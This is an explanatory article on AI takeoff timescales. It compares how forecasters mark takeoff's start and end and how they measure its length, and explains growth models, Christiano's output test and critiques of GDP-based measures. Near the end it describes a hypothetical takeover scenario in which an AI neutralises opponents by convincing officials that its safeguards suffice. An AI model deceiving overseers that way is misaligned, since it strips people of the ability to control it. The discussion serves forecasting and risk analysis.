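# AI takeoff timescales: how they are classified and what sets the pace

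## What AI takeoff means

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching people at important work to far exceeding them. More exactly, it runs from one chosen level of AI capability or impact to a much higher one. Forecasters call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long they expect it to last. But they choose different levels and measure the time in different ways, so two people who both say "slow" may have different futures in mind.

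The length of a takeoff matters mainly because it affects how much people can do while it is happening. In a takeoff of a few months, a company or government half a year ahead of its rivals might gain a technological lead that nobody could overcome, and legislators would have almost no time to react to early warnings. A takeoff of several decades would give societies time to adjust by trial and error, as they usually have with new technology.

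### Takeoff and timelines

AI takeoff concerns the time between milestones in AI development, whereas timelines are forecasts of the date at which AI reaches one milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. A forecast of AGI in 2030 leaves open whether superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive in 2031, in 2060 or never.

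On that second question, Sarma and colleagues find that views vary very widely. Some people expect AI that automates AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others think superintelligence might come a decade or more after fully automated research, because algorithmic progress meets diminishing returns or is held back by hardware, data or missing theoretical insights.

People who agree on when AI will reach a given capability could still disagree about how fast technology will advance afterwards. To illustrate this, Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, supposes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that AI becomes able in mid-2028 to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields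 would make in each calendar year afterwards. On a classic fast view, AI improves its own software so quickly that vastly superhuman systems appear within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow within months or even days. On a slow view, the acceleration comes only once machines also automate the physical side of producing AI, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics think automated science would speed research up modestly, or would just keep it going at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

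The answers to the two questions tend to be correlated. Tom Davidson, who built one of the main takeoff models, points out in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that AI systems short of AGI already do some cognitive work, and that counting this work brings the expected date of AGI closer. For similar reasons, Cotra expects slower takeoffs to go with later starting dates. Definitions also contribute to the correlation. Cotra notes in a post on Planned Obsolescence that people with the very shortest timelines often have a less demanding version of AGI in mind, and AGI in that sense is further from superintelligence.

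Still, short or long timelines can be combined with slow or fast takeoff, and people have based strategies on particular combinations. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumed that the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then for capabilities to increase gradually.

### From Good's argument to forecasting models

The core idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who considered an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent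 machines to design all later machines.

Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good relies on an unstated step, in which the second machine designs a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement. Good's premises do not specify how much each machine improves on the last, or how long each redesign takes. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the machines would improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Whether an explosion follows therefore depends on the size and speed of the improvements, which most later work tries to quantify.

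Good also predicted that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from his 1965 paper. They did not, but this has little bearing on his argument, which concerns what happens once the machine exists.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put the feedback into equations. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quoted Good at length and made superhuman intelligence the essence of what Vinge called the Singularity. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with speed classes from minutes to centuries. Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy shifted attention to the earlier period between AI that is below human level but already hugely important and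 AI at human level, arguing that the larger disagreement is about how long this period will last. In 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures combined timelines and takeoff in a single model, which estimates when AI will automate coding and then how long the later milestones will take.

### Growth and doubling times

Much of the argument about takeoff speed is about the shape of a growth curve. The shapes are easiest to tell apart by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

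The table shows three quantities that each double in the first year. Each cell gives the month in which the quantity reaches the level on the left, with the length of that doubling in brackets.

| Level reached | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | month 12 (12 months) | month 12 (12 months) | month 12 (12 months) |
| 4 times the start | month 36 (24 months) | month 24 (12 months) | month 18 (6 months) |
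| 8 times the start | month 84 (48 months) | month 36 (12 months) | month 21 (3 months) |

After one year, the totals in all the columns are the same. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, the exponential quantity has needed ten years and the accelerating one slightly less than two. The doubling times in the last column (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 24 months, so the quantity would double infinitely many times before the 24-month mark, the kind of point mathematicians call a singularity.

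Solomonoff's model shows how a feedback loop could produce this pattern. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips and do all the work of making chips faster. When chip speed doubles, the researchers think twice as fast and need half the time for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the singularity comes at the end of year four.

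The general case is often written as dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and p is how strongly current capability feeds into further progress. Growth is linear when p = 0, faster than linear but slower than exponential when p is between 0 and 1, and exponential when p = 1. Any p above 1 gives a singularity. In models of AI research, p depends largely on the returns to research effort, meaning how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

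Ord shows that this equation makes singularities look easier to reach than they are. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on, growth would always be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Each round of feedback also takes time, because developers must train a model before it can help design its successor, and a new generation of chips needs new production processes. If there is a minimum time for each round, a singularity is impossible however large the gain per round. Ord thinks growth could plausibly begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off at some ceiling. Hardly anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, so the useful question is how much AI improves before the acceleration stops.

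The shape also depends on the measuring scale, so a claim that AI progress is exponential means little without a stated measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### The inputs to AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means the chips and other computing resources that developers use to build and run AI. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into performance, and data is the text, images and artificially generated material that models learn from. Takeoff models usually add a fourth input, research labour, which is the work of the people who invent algorithms, run experiments and prepare data. AI now does some of this work, so it helps to improve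 AI, as in Good's loop.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if algorithms improve about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Forecasters therefore combine compute and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training compute grows about 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. At those rates, a developer's effective compute would grow 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times in a year, and the new model would be about as capable as one trained with the old algorithms on 13.5 times the old compute.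 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to one million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a barely coherent model it had released about four years earlier.

Multiplying the two factors assumes they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. If that is right, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is a result of growing compute, and would slow if compute stopped growing. The term "effective compute" also has a second meaning in the technical literature. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the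 amount of research work, counted in researcher-equivalents, that AI can supply when it runs on a given stock of chips.

### Four questions for any classification

"Fast" and "slow" become claims that someone could check only when their author has answered four questions.

The length of a takeoff depends on which milestones mark its start and end, and milestones that sound alike can have very different forecast dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The length also depends on whether the milestones measure AI's capabilities or its effects on the world. In Cotra's fast view, physical technology barely changes while AI software improves explosively, so an observer outside the AI companies would date the start of takeoff later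 than the companies' staff would.

Some writers measure takeoff in calendar time, which is useful to a legislature that wants to know whether it can pass a law before the next big change. Others measure it against economic growth, because far more changes in a year when world output doubles than in an ordinary year.

*In what shape?* A takeoff of three years might consist of steady acceleration, or of 35 quiet months and one enormous jump.

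Software can improve quickly on existing chips if AI does the research. A takeoff that also needs new chips, factories and power stations is limited by how quickly they can be built. Much of the difference between Cotra's fast and slow views comes from whether software improvements are enough to drive takeoff.

The answer to the last question can change a forecast considerably even when the other answers stay the same. In December 2025 the AI Futures model, run with co-author Eli Lifland's settings, gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three calendar years of AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model covered AI software research and a growing supply of compute, but left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, largely because of those omissions.

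## Where takeoff starts and ends: the competing milestones

Some forecasters mark the start and end of takeoff by what AI can do and others by how much of the economy it runs, while one AI company looks at how fast its own models improve. The end points alone differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who ask how much time is left may mean the time until an AI system has some particular ability, until AI changes the physical world, or until people drop out of AI research. They may also mean the time until human decisions no longer affect the outcome, until AI visibly takes over, or until everybody dies.

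### Human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to do every intellectual task a person can and AI becoming superintelligent. During this period, machines no longer need human help. If it is short, one company or government might gain an overwhelming lead, or "decisive strategic advantage". But Baumann notes in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that AI could provide such an advantage before it was superintelligent, in which case Bostrom's end point would come after the event that people worry about.

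Baumann objects mainly to the starting point. He doubts that "human-level" will ever describe a machine well, because AI's strengths are so uneven. When he wrote, machines were superhuman at chess and Go but tended to lack common sense. They also differ from people in speed, reliability and ease of copying. If AI stays this uneven, it will match people at every task only when its worst ability has caught up, and by then it will be far ahead at most other things.

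Suppose an AI has ten skills, each with a score on which 100 is the human level. Today the scores are 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 130, and every skill gains 20 points a year. The weakest skill reaches 100 after three years, when the strongest is at 190. Six of the ten skills reach the human level during those three years, but on Bostrom's definition takeoff starts only at the end of them. Baumann concludes that human-level AI belongs at the end of the transition.

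Baumann accepts that the objection would weaken if there were reason to expect AI's uneven abilities to become much more like human ones. Developers might bring that about by working on their systems' worst weaknesses. Still, anyone announcing the start of takeoff in Bostrom's sense would have to show that people were no longer better at any intellectual task, and critics could dispute the claim as long as they could find one exception.

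### AI's share of the economy

Baumann instead proposes measuring the fraction of the world's economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Takeoff would run from the date when AI accounts for, say, 10% of the economy to the date when it accounts for 90%. He likes this measure because it applies whether AI is one powerful system in one place or many products that firms gradually adopt. Uneven capabilities are also less of a problem for this measure, because AI with glaring weaknesses can still take over a lot of work.

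Baumann suggests testing for acceleration by comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. If AI spread along the symmetrical S-shaped curve that economists often use for new technologies, the two periods would be equally long. If the first took seven years and the second took three, that would suggest that something was speeding up the process.

In measuring AI's share of the economy, Baumann would count only systems that make their own decisions in some relevant sense, which excludes ordinary software. Where people and AI work on the same product, someone would have to divide the credit between them, which Baumann thinks people can do reasonably well by intuition. AI might also reach a large share mostly through new tasks that people could never do profitably, in which case it would dominate the economy without having displaced many workers.

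This pair of milestones is the closest to what governments already measure, and the most informative about jobs and incomes. It is much less informative about the most capable systems, because firms may take years to start using AI for a job it can already do. In December 2025, AI Futures put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of world output. Revenue is a poor gauge of AI's contribution, since customers may gain much more than they pay. Judged by revenue alone, AI would have seemed to be having almost no effect at that time, even though staff at those companies already said it was speeding up their research.

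If firms do not deploy capable AI, Baumann would instead measure the share of economic activity that AI *could* take over. Davidson's measure is similar.

### The share of tasks AI could take over

For Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for all of them. Each part of this definition has a specific meaning:

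- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's job therefore includes some cognitive tasks, such as making sense of what the plumber sees.
- Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020.
- "Readily" means that firms would profit from reorganising their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
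- "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. If AI could do an accountant's work but the world's chips could run only a thousand copies, it could perform accounting without being able to automate it.

Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold could be met by a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Baumann's starting point, 10% of the economy, is also about $10 trillion. The two definitions therefore start with AI of similar economic value, but Davidson's AI only has to be capable of producing that value, while Baumann's must already be producing it.

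Davidson focuses on the transition to human-level AI, and expects the step from there to superintelligence to take less than a year. He also considered defining takeoff by economic growth, as the period in which it rises from 5% a year to 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could delay AI's effect on output even if its abilities were increasing explosively. Human-level AI matters to Davidson as an end point for more than economic reasons, because he believes it could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

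His comments on prices also raise a problem for Baumann's measure. Once machines do a task cheaply, the share of world output spent on it tends to fall. AI could therefore do nearly all the world's cognitive work and still account for well under 90% of the economy.

Davidson acknowledges that his own measure has weaknesses. The percentage of tasks AI can do would be hard to measure and depends on the cost, and the economy keeps creating new tasks, some of them because of AI. Baumann's objection also applies to the end point. If AI could do 99% of tasks but struggled with the last 1%, takeoff by his measure would continue until AI had mastered those too, however superhuman it was at the rest.

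No existing statistic gives this percentage. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market, then $10 billion to $100 billion by various estimates, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Inferring what AI can do from what customers pay for works when firms adopt new abilities promptly. It fails when ability is far ahead of use, which is the situation the measure is designed for.

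### Stages in automating AI research

The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term AGI and uses a series of narrower milestones. Each of the early ones marks the point when AI research no longer needs humans for one kind of work. The first is programming, and the next is research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

The plain definitions of two milestones describe a choice a company would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without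 any AI.

The group's forecasting model uses more exact versions, which AI Futures set out in December 2025.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Computing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Without human coders, keep a present-day AI company moving as fast as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do everything an AC can, with research taste as good as if every human researcher there matched the best one | 1% of the company's compute, besides the coding allowance |
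| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | Same as SAR |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Able to do any 10% of those jobs at once with half of US AI compute |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do the same 95% of jobs, but exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | None given |

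AI Futures turns the "gap" in the last row into a number using standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. The method first imagines an unlimited supply of people like those in the relevant group, as if from parallel Earths, and finds what percentage of them the AI would beat. It then converts that percentage into standard deviations above the median on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The condition for superintelligence is

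AI's score − best human's score = 2 × (best human's score − median professional's score).

Suppose the best practitioner of some occupation is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. Superintelligence would then be 8 standard deviations above that practitioner, or 12 above the median. AI Futures takes the median from a hypothetical group in which everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college entrance exam, has trained for the occupation, so that the size and quality of the actual profession do not affect the standard.

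A threshold of 12 standard deviations above the human median gives a model a definite endpoint, but nobody could check it by comparing an AI with people, because on a normal curve fewer than one person in 10<sup>32</sup> would reach it. Observers would have to judge superintelligence by what the AI achieved.

The earlier milestones are also hard to observe, because they compare AI with a kind of company that will be gone by the time they are reached. An AC is judged against a present-day company whose coders have no AI, but real coders will have worked with AI for years before an AC arrives. The AI Futures Project first estimated where the milestone falls using time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which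 time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, with revenue as a further gauge.

A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. In the group's April 2025 work, a SAR had to match what a company's best researchers could do if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. The newer definition only requires a SAR to match the best researchers, so SAR forecasts from early 2025 and late 2026 refer to different levels of capability.

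The series is useful for tracking how AI improves AI because it shows which human contribution still limits research. It is less reliable for other purposes. AI Futures describes the way its model translates research ability into general ability as very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are less secure than its dates for an AC. None of the milestones requires anyone outside the AI companies to use the systems.

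### Twice the old pace of progress

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a rate of progress as one threshold for stronger safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets this threshold at AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now the company tests for this only in AI research, because it expects AI to be relatively strong there and thinks faster AI progress could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

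Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first resembles a SAR, and requires that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI. It measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration. A doubling that came only from buying more chips would not count.

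Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. A gain of 18 times would be only about 1.3 times the old pace. Making researchers twice as productive would not double the rate either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour, and that they are only one input to capabilities.

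In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6 Cotra argued that it had already done so, citing an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On November 10 Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

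A day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The word "expect" makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because Anthropic can act before the faster models exist. It also makes the threshold a poor way to date the start of takeoff, because the date depends on when the company forms a judgement. A doubled rate doesn't measure how capable AI has become, and the policy gives no later rate that would mark the end of the acceleration. If progress slowed again in 2027, Anthropic would have met the threshold without a takeoff following.

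### What AI researchers would watch for

AI researchers recognise some of these milestones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

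Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming, becomes more autonomous and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages. AI first speeds researchers up while they supervise it closely, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction between an automated coder (AC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This agreement is not fully independent evidence, though, because the interviewers asked participants about the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

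Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would change the participant's mind. Coding came up most often, eight times. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI. Others would watch for AI that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Demonstrations came up five times, such as an AI that trains a small language model with very little human help. Three participants wanted to see a large measured speed-up, such as AI making researchers ten times as productive. One would look for AI's abilities becoming more even, which would also answer Baumann's objection.

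Participants also saw a difficulty with any such list when they discussed "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. It is easy to tell when AI reaches a benchmark score, but AI may reach it without the acceleration that people feared. For example, AI had already succeeded in mathematics competitions, one of the suggested demonstrations, by the time of the interviews. A tenfold speed-up is closer to what matters but harder to establish. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in late 2026. If they are right, AI passed the tenfold milestone little more than a year after the interviews, but an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

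The sample was small and not random, and one author alone developed the categories for the answers. The questions were about AI that speeds up AI research, so it is unsurprising that the most common answers concerned research and coding, and none concerned a share of the economy. At least one participant, at a leading AI company, doubted that there would be any clear event to watch for and expected automated research to resemble a growing supply of labour, with no sharp boundary.

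### One invented history

The dates in this example are invented. Suppose AI becomes able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2026. An AC arrives in January 2028, TED-AI in January 2029 and superintelligence in July 2029. AI accounts for 10% of the world economy in 2029 and 90% in 2039.

For simplicity, suppose also that TED-AI counts as human-level AI in Bostrom's sense, and that it arrives in the same month that AI becomes able to automate 100% of cognitive tasks. In reality, these milestones could arrive at different times. TED-AI must match top experts, while Davidson requires only the standard of a human professional, but also enough chips to replace everyone at once.

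| Start and end of takeoff | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | January 2026 to January 2029 | 3 years |
| AC to superintelligence (AI Futures) | January 2028 to July 2029 | 18 months |
| Human-level AI to superintelligence (Bostrom) | January 2029 to July 2029 | 6 months |
| 10% to 90% of the economy (Baumann) | 2029 to 2039 | 10 years |

In August 2029, someone using Bostrom's pair of milestones would say that takeoff had been fast and was over, while someone using Baumann's would say that it had hardly begun and would be slow, even though they agreed about every event so far. An employment minister who planned for ten years of change might be right about the labour market but would still have had only six months between the first human-level system and the first superintelligent one. A security official who started preparing in January 2029 would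 have missed three years in which AI went from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

People living through these events would also learn of them out of order. Nobody would have noticed the 20% mark in January 2026, and economists might still be arguing about its date years later. Staff at the leading company might suspect in early 2028 that they had an AC but be unable to prove it. Economic statistics lag, so if AI reached 10% of the economy late in 2029, the figures might not confirm it until 2030, several months after superintelligence first existed.

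## Calendar years, economic growth and other clocks

People who agree on where takeoff starts and ends can still disagree about how long it lasts. Most forecasters measure it in calendar years, but some measure it by how much the economy grows or how far technology advances, so a year of rapid change counts for more than a slow one.

### Calendar time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the calendar time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments could react to events, and developers could test each system before building a somewhat more powerful one. In a fast takeoff, people could do little that they had not prepared beforehand. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom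 thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude a slow one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the boundaries differently from Bostrom, calling a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Cotra's slow takeoff, in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years, would also be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Because the labels vary, the number of years is a better basis for comparing forecasts from different authors.

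A total in calendar time also doesn't show when most of the change happens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models an 18-month takeoff from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. In the model, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and the growing supply of chips doubles research capacity every year. The first half of the gain on the paper's capability scale takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three. Governments that waited until the halfway point in capability to start negotiating a treaty would have about three months left, rather than the nine they might have expected from the 18-month total.

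### Economic and political time

Baumann doubts that calendar time is the most useful measure. Suppose the world is already changing 20 times as fast as today when takeoff begins, perhaps because people can emulate human brains on computers. A takeoff that lasted one calendar year would then involve as much change as about 20 years at today's pace.

His main alternative, economic time, counts the growth of world output. Output currently doubles about every 20 years, which means growth of about 3.5% a year, so each doubling counts as 20 years however long it really takes:

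economic time = 20 years × log<sub>2</sub>(output at the end ÷ output at the start).

Each doubling of output counts as 20 years of economic time, so a quadrupling counts as 40. Suppose a takeoff lasts three calendar years and output doubles in each of them. That is 60 years of economic time, so the takeoff is fast by the calendar but slow by the economic clock. If output grew at its usual 3.5% a year instead, only three years of economic time would pass, and the takeoff would be fast on both clocks.

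Economic time therefore distinguishes a takeoff that transforms the economy along the way from one that leaves most of the world unchanged until it is over. But when AI itself causes the growth, the more it transforms the economy, the longer takeoff lasts in economic time. A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still leave little calendar time to prepare. Baumann acknowledges that the concept fails if growth is zero or negative, since economic time would stop or run backwards.

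Political time measures changes in societies' values and in the relative power of people and institutions. Ten years of political time contain ten times as much of this change as an average year does now. Nobody has a unit for such change, and Baumann notes that converting political time to ordinary years also depends on how the change accumulates. Ten ordinary years bring ten times as much change as one if power keeps shifting in the same direction. If the shifts are random and often cancel out, the total grows only with the square root of time, so that much change takes 100 ordinary years.

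Political change might lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth, and it might speed up when the economy collapses. Baumann finds it plausible that takeoff will be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time.

### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* requires the longer doubling to be complete before the shorter one begins. The table applies the test to two invented histories, with output set to 100 in 2030.

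| Annual output at the start of | Gradual history | Abrupt history |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 110 | 103 |
| 2032 | 125 | 106 |
| 2033 | 150 | 109 |
| 2034 | 200 | 113 |
| 2035 | 300 | 130 |
| 2036 | 600 | 260 |

In the gradual history, output doubles between 2030 and 2034, before it first doubles within a single year in 2035, so takeoff is slow. In the abrupt history, output also doubles during 2035, but the largest four-year rise before then is only 26%, from 103 to 130, so takeoff is fast. Output does more than double between 2032 and 2036, but only because that period includes 2035. If output never doubled within a year, there would be no takeoff to classify.

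A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, more than five times the rate that Baumann treats as normal.

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The same pattern probably also occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not fit the pattern. The prehistoric estimates are sparse, but they suggest that a fast takeoff would be very unusual but not unprecedented.

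Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* turns the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2. His best guess was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4 during the transition, and that later ones would be slightly below 2.

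A history can also pass Christiano's test narrowly. In a reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers AI that substitutes perfectly for people and triples its output every year. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from 100 units to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that rise began, AI produced only about one unit, so the total almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI's output instead grew tenfold each year, the history could fail the test, because the total could jump from about 112 to 225 in one year after AI had added only about 12 units in all the years before.

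Christiano first gave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by this test and later raised it to 40–50%, with most of the probability on cases close to the boundary. He also expected some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how AI research is valued relative to other mental work.

### Events that output may miss

The main objection to using output to measure takeoff is that the events people worry about might happen before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's capabilities, but they might depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays.

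AI could change politics or war before it speeds up economic growth, partly because of cost. AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, whereas a single system that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Companies also need time to design products, test them and build factories. Political and military change can be quicker. Hernán Cortés, for example, took two years to conquer Mexico.

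Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Anyone watching output alone would have missed a change in world power that was already hard to reverse. Kokotajlo accepts that the analogy is far from perfect, and that the point of no return might instead come years after growth accelerates.

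In one of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by convincing officials that its safeguards are sufficient. Economic output later doubles over four years, and then within one. Christiano's test would count this takeoff as slow, even though people had lost control before most of the growth.

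Kokotajlo would instead judge how slow a takeoff is by five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from.
- The leading AI systems differ from one another.
- Many more people are worried about the risks.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- New technology has already made the world strange and eventful.

These conditions are closer to the reasons people care about speed. However, they have no precise thresholds, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, and some could hold while others did not. They also don't measure duration, so two people could agree about all five and still not know whether takeoff had taken one year or ten.

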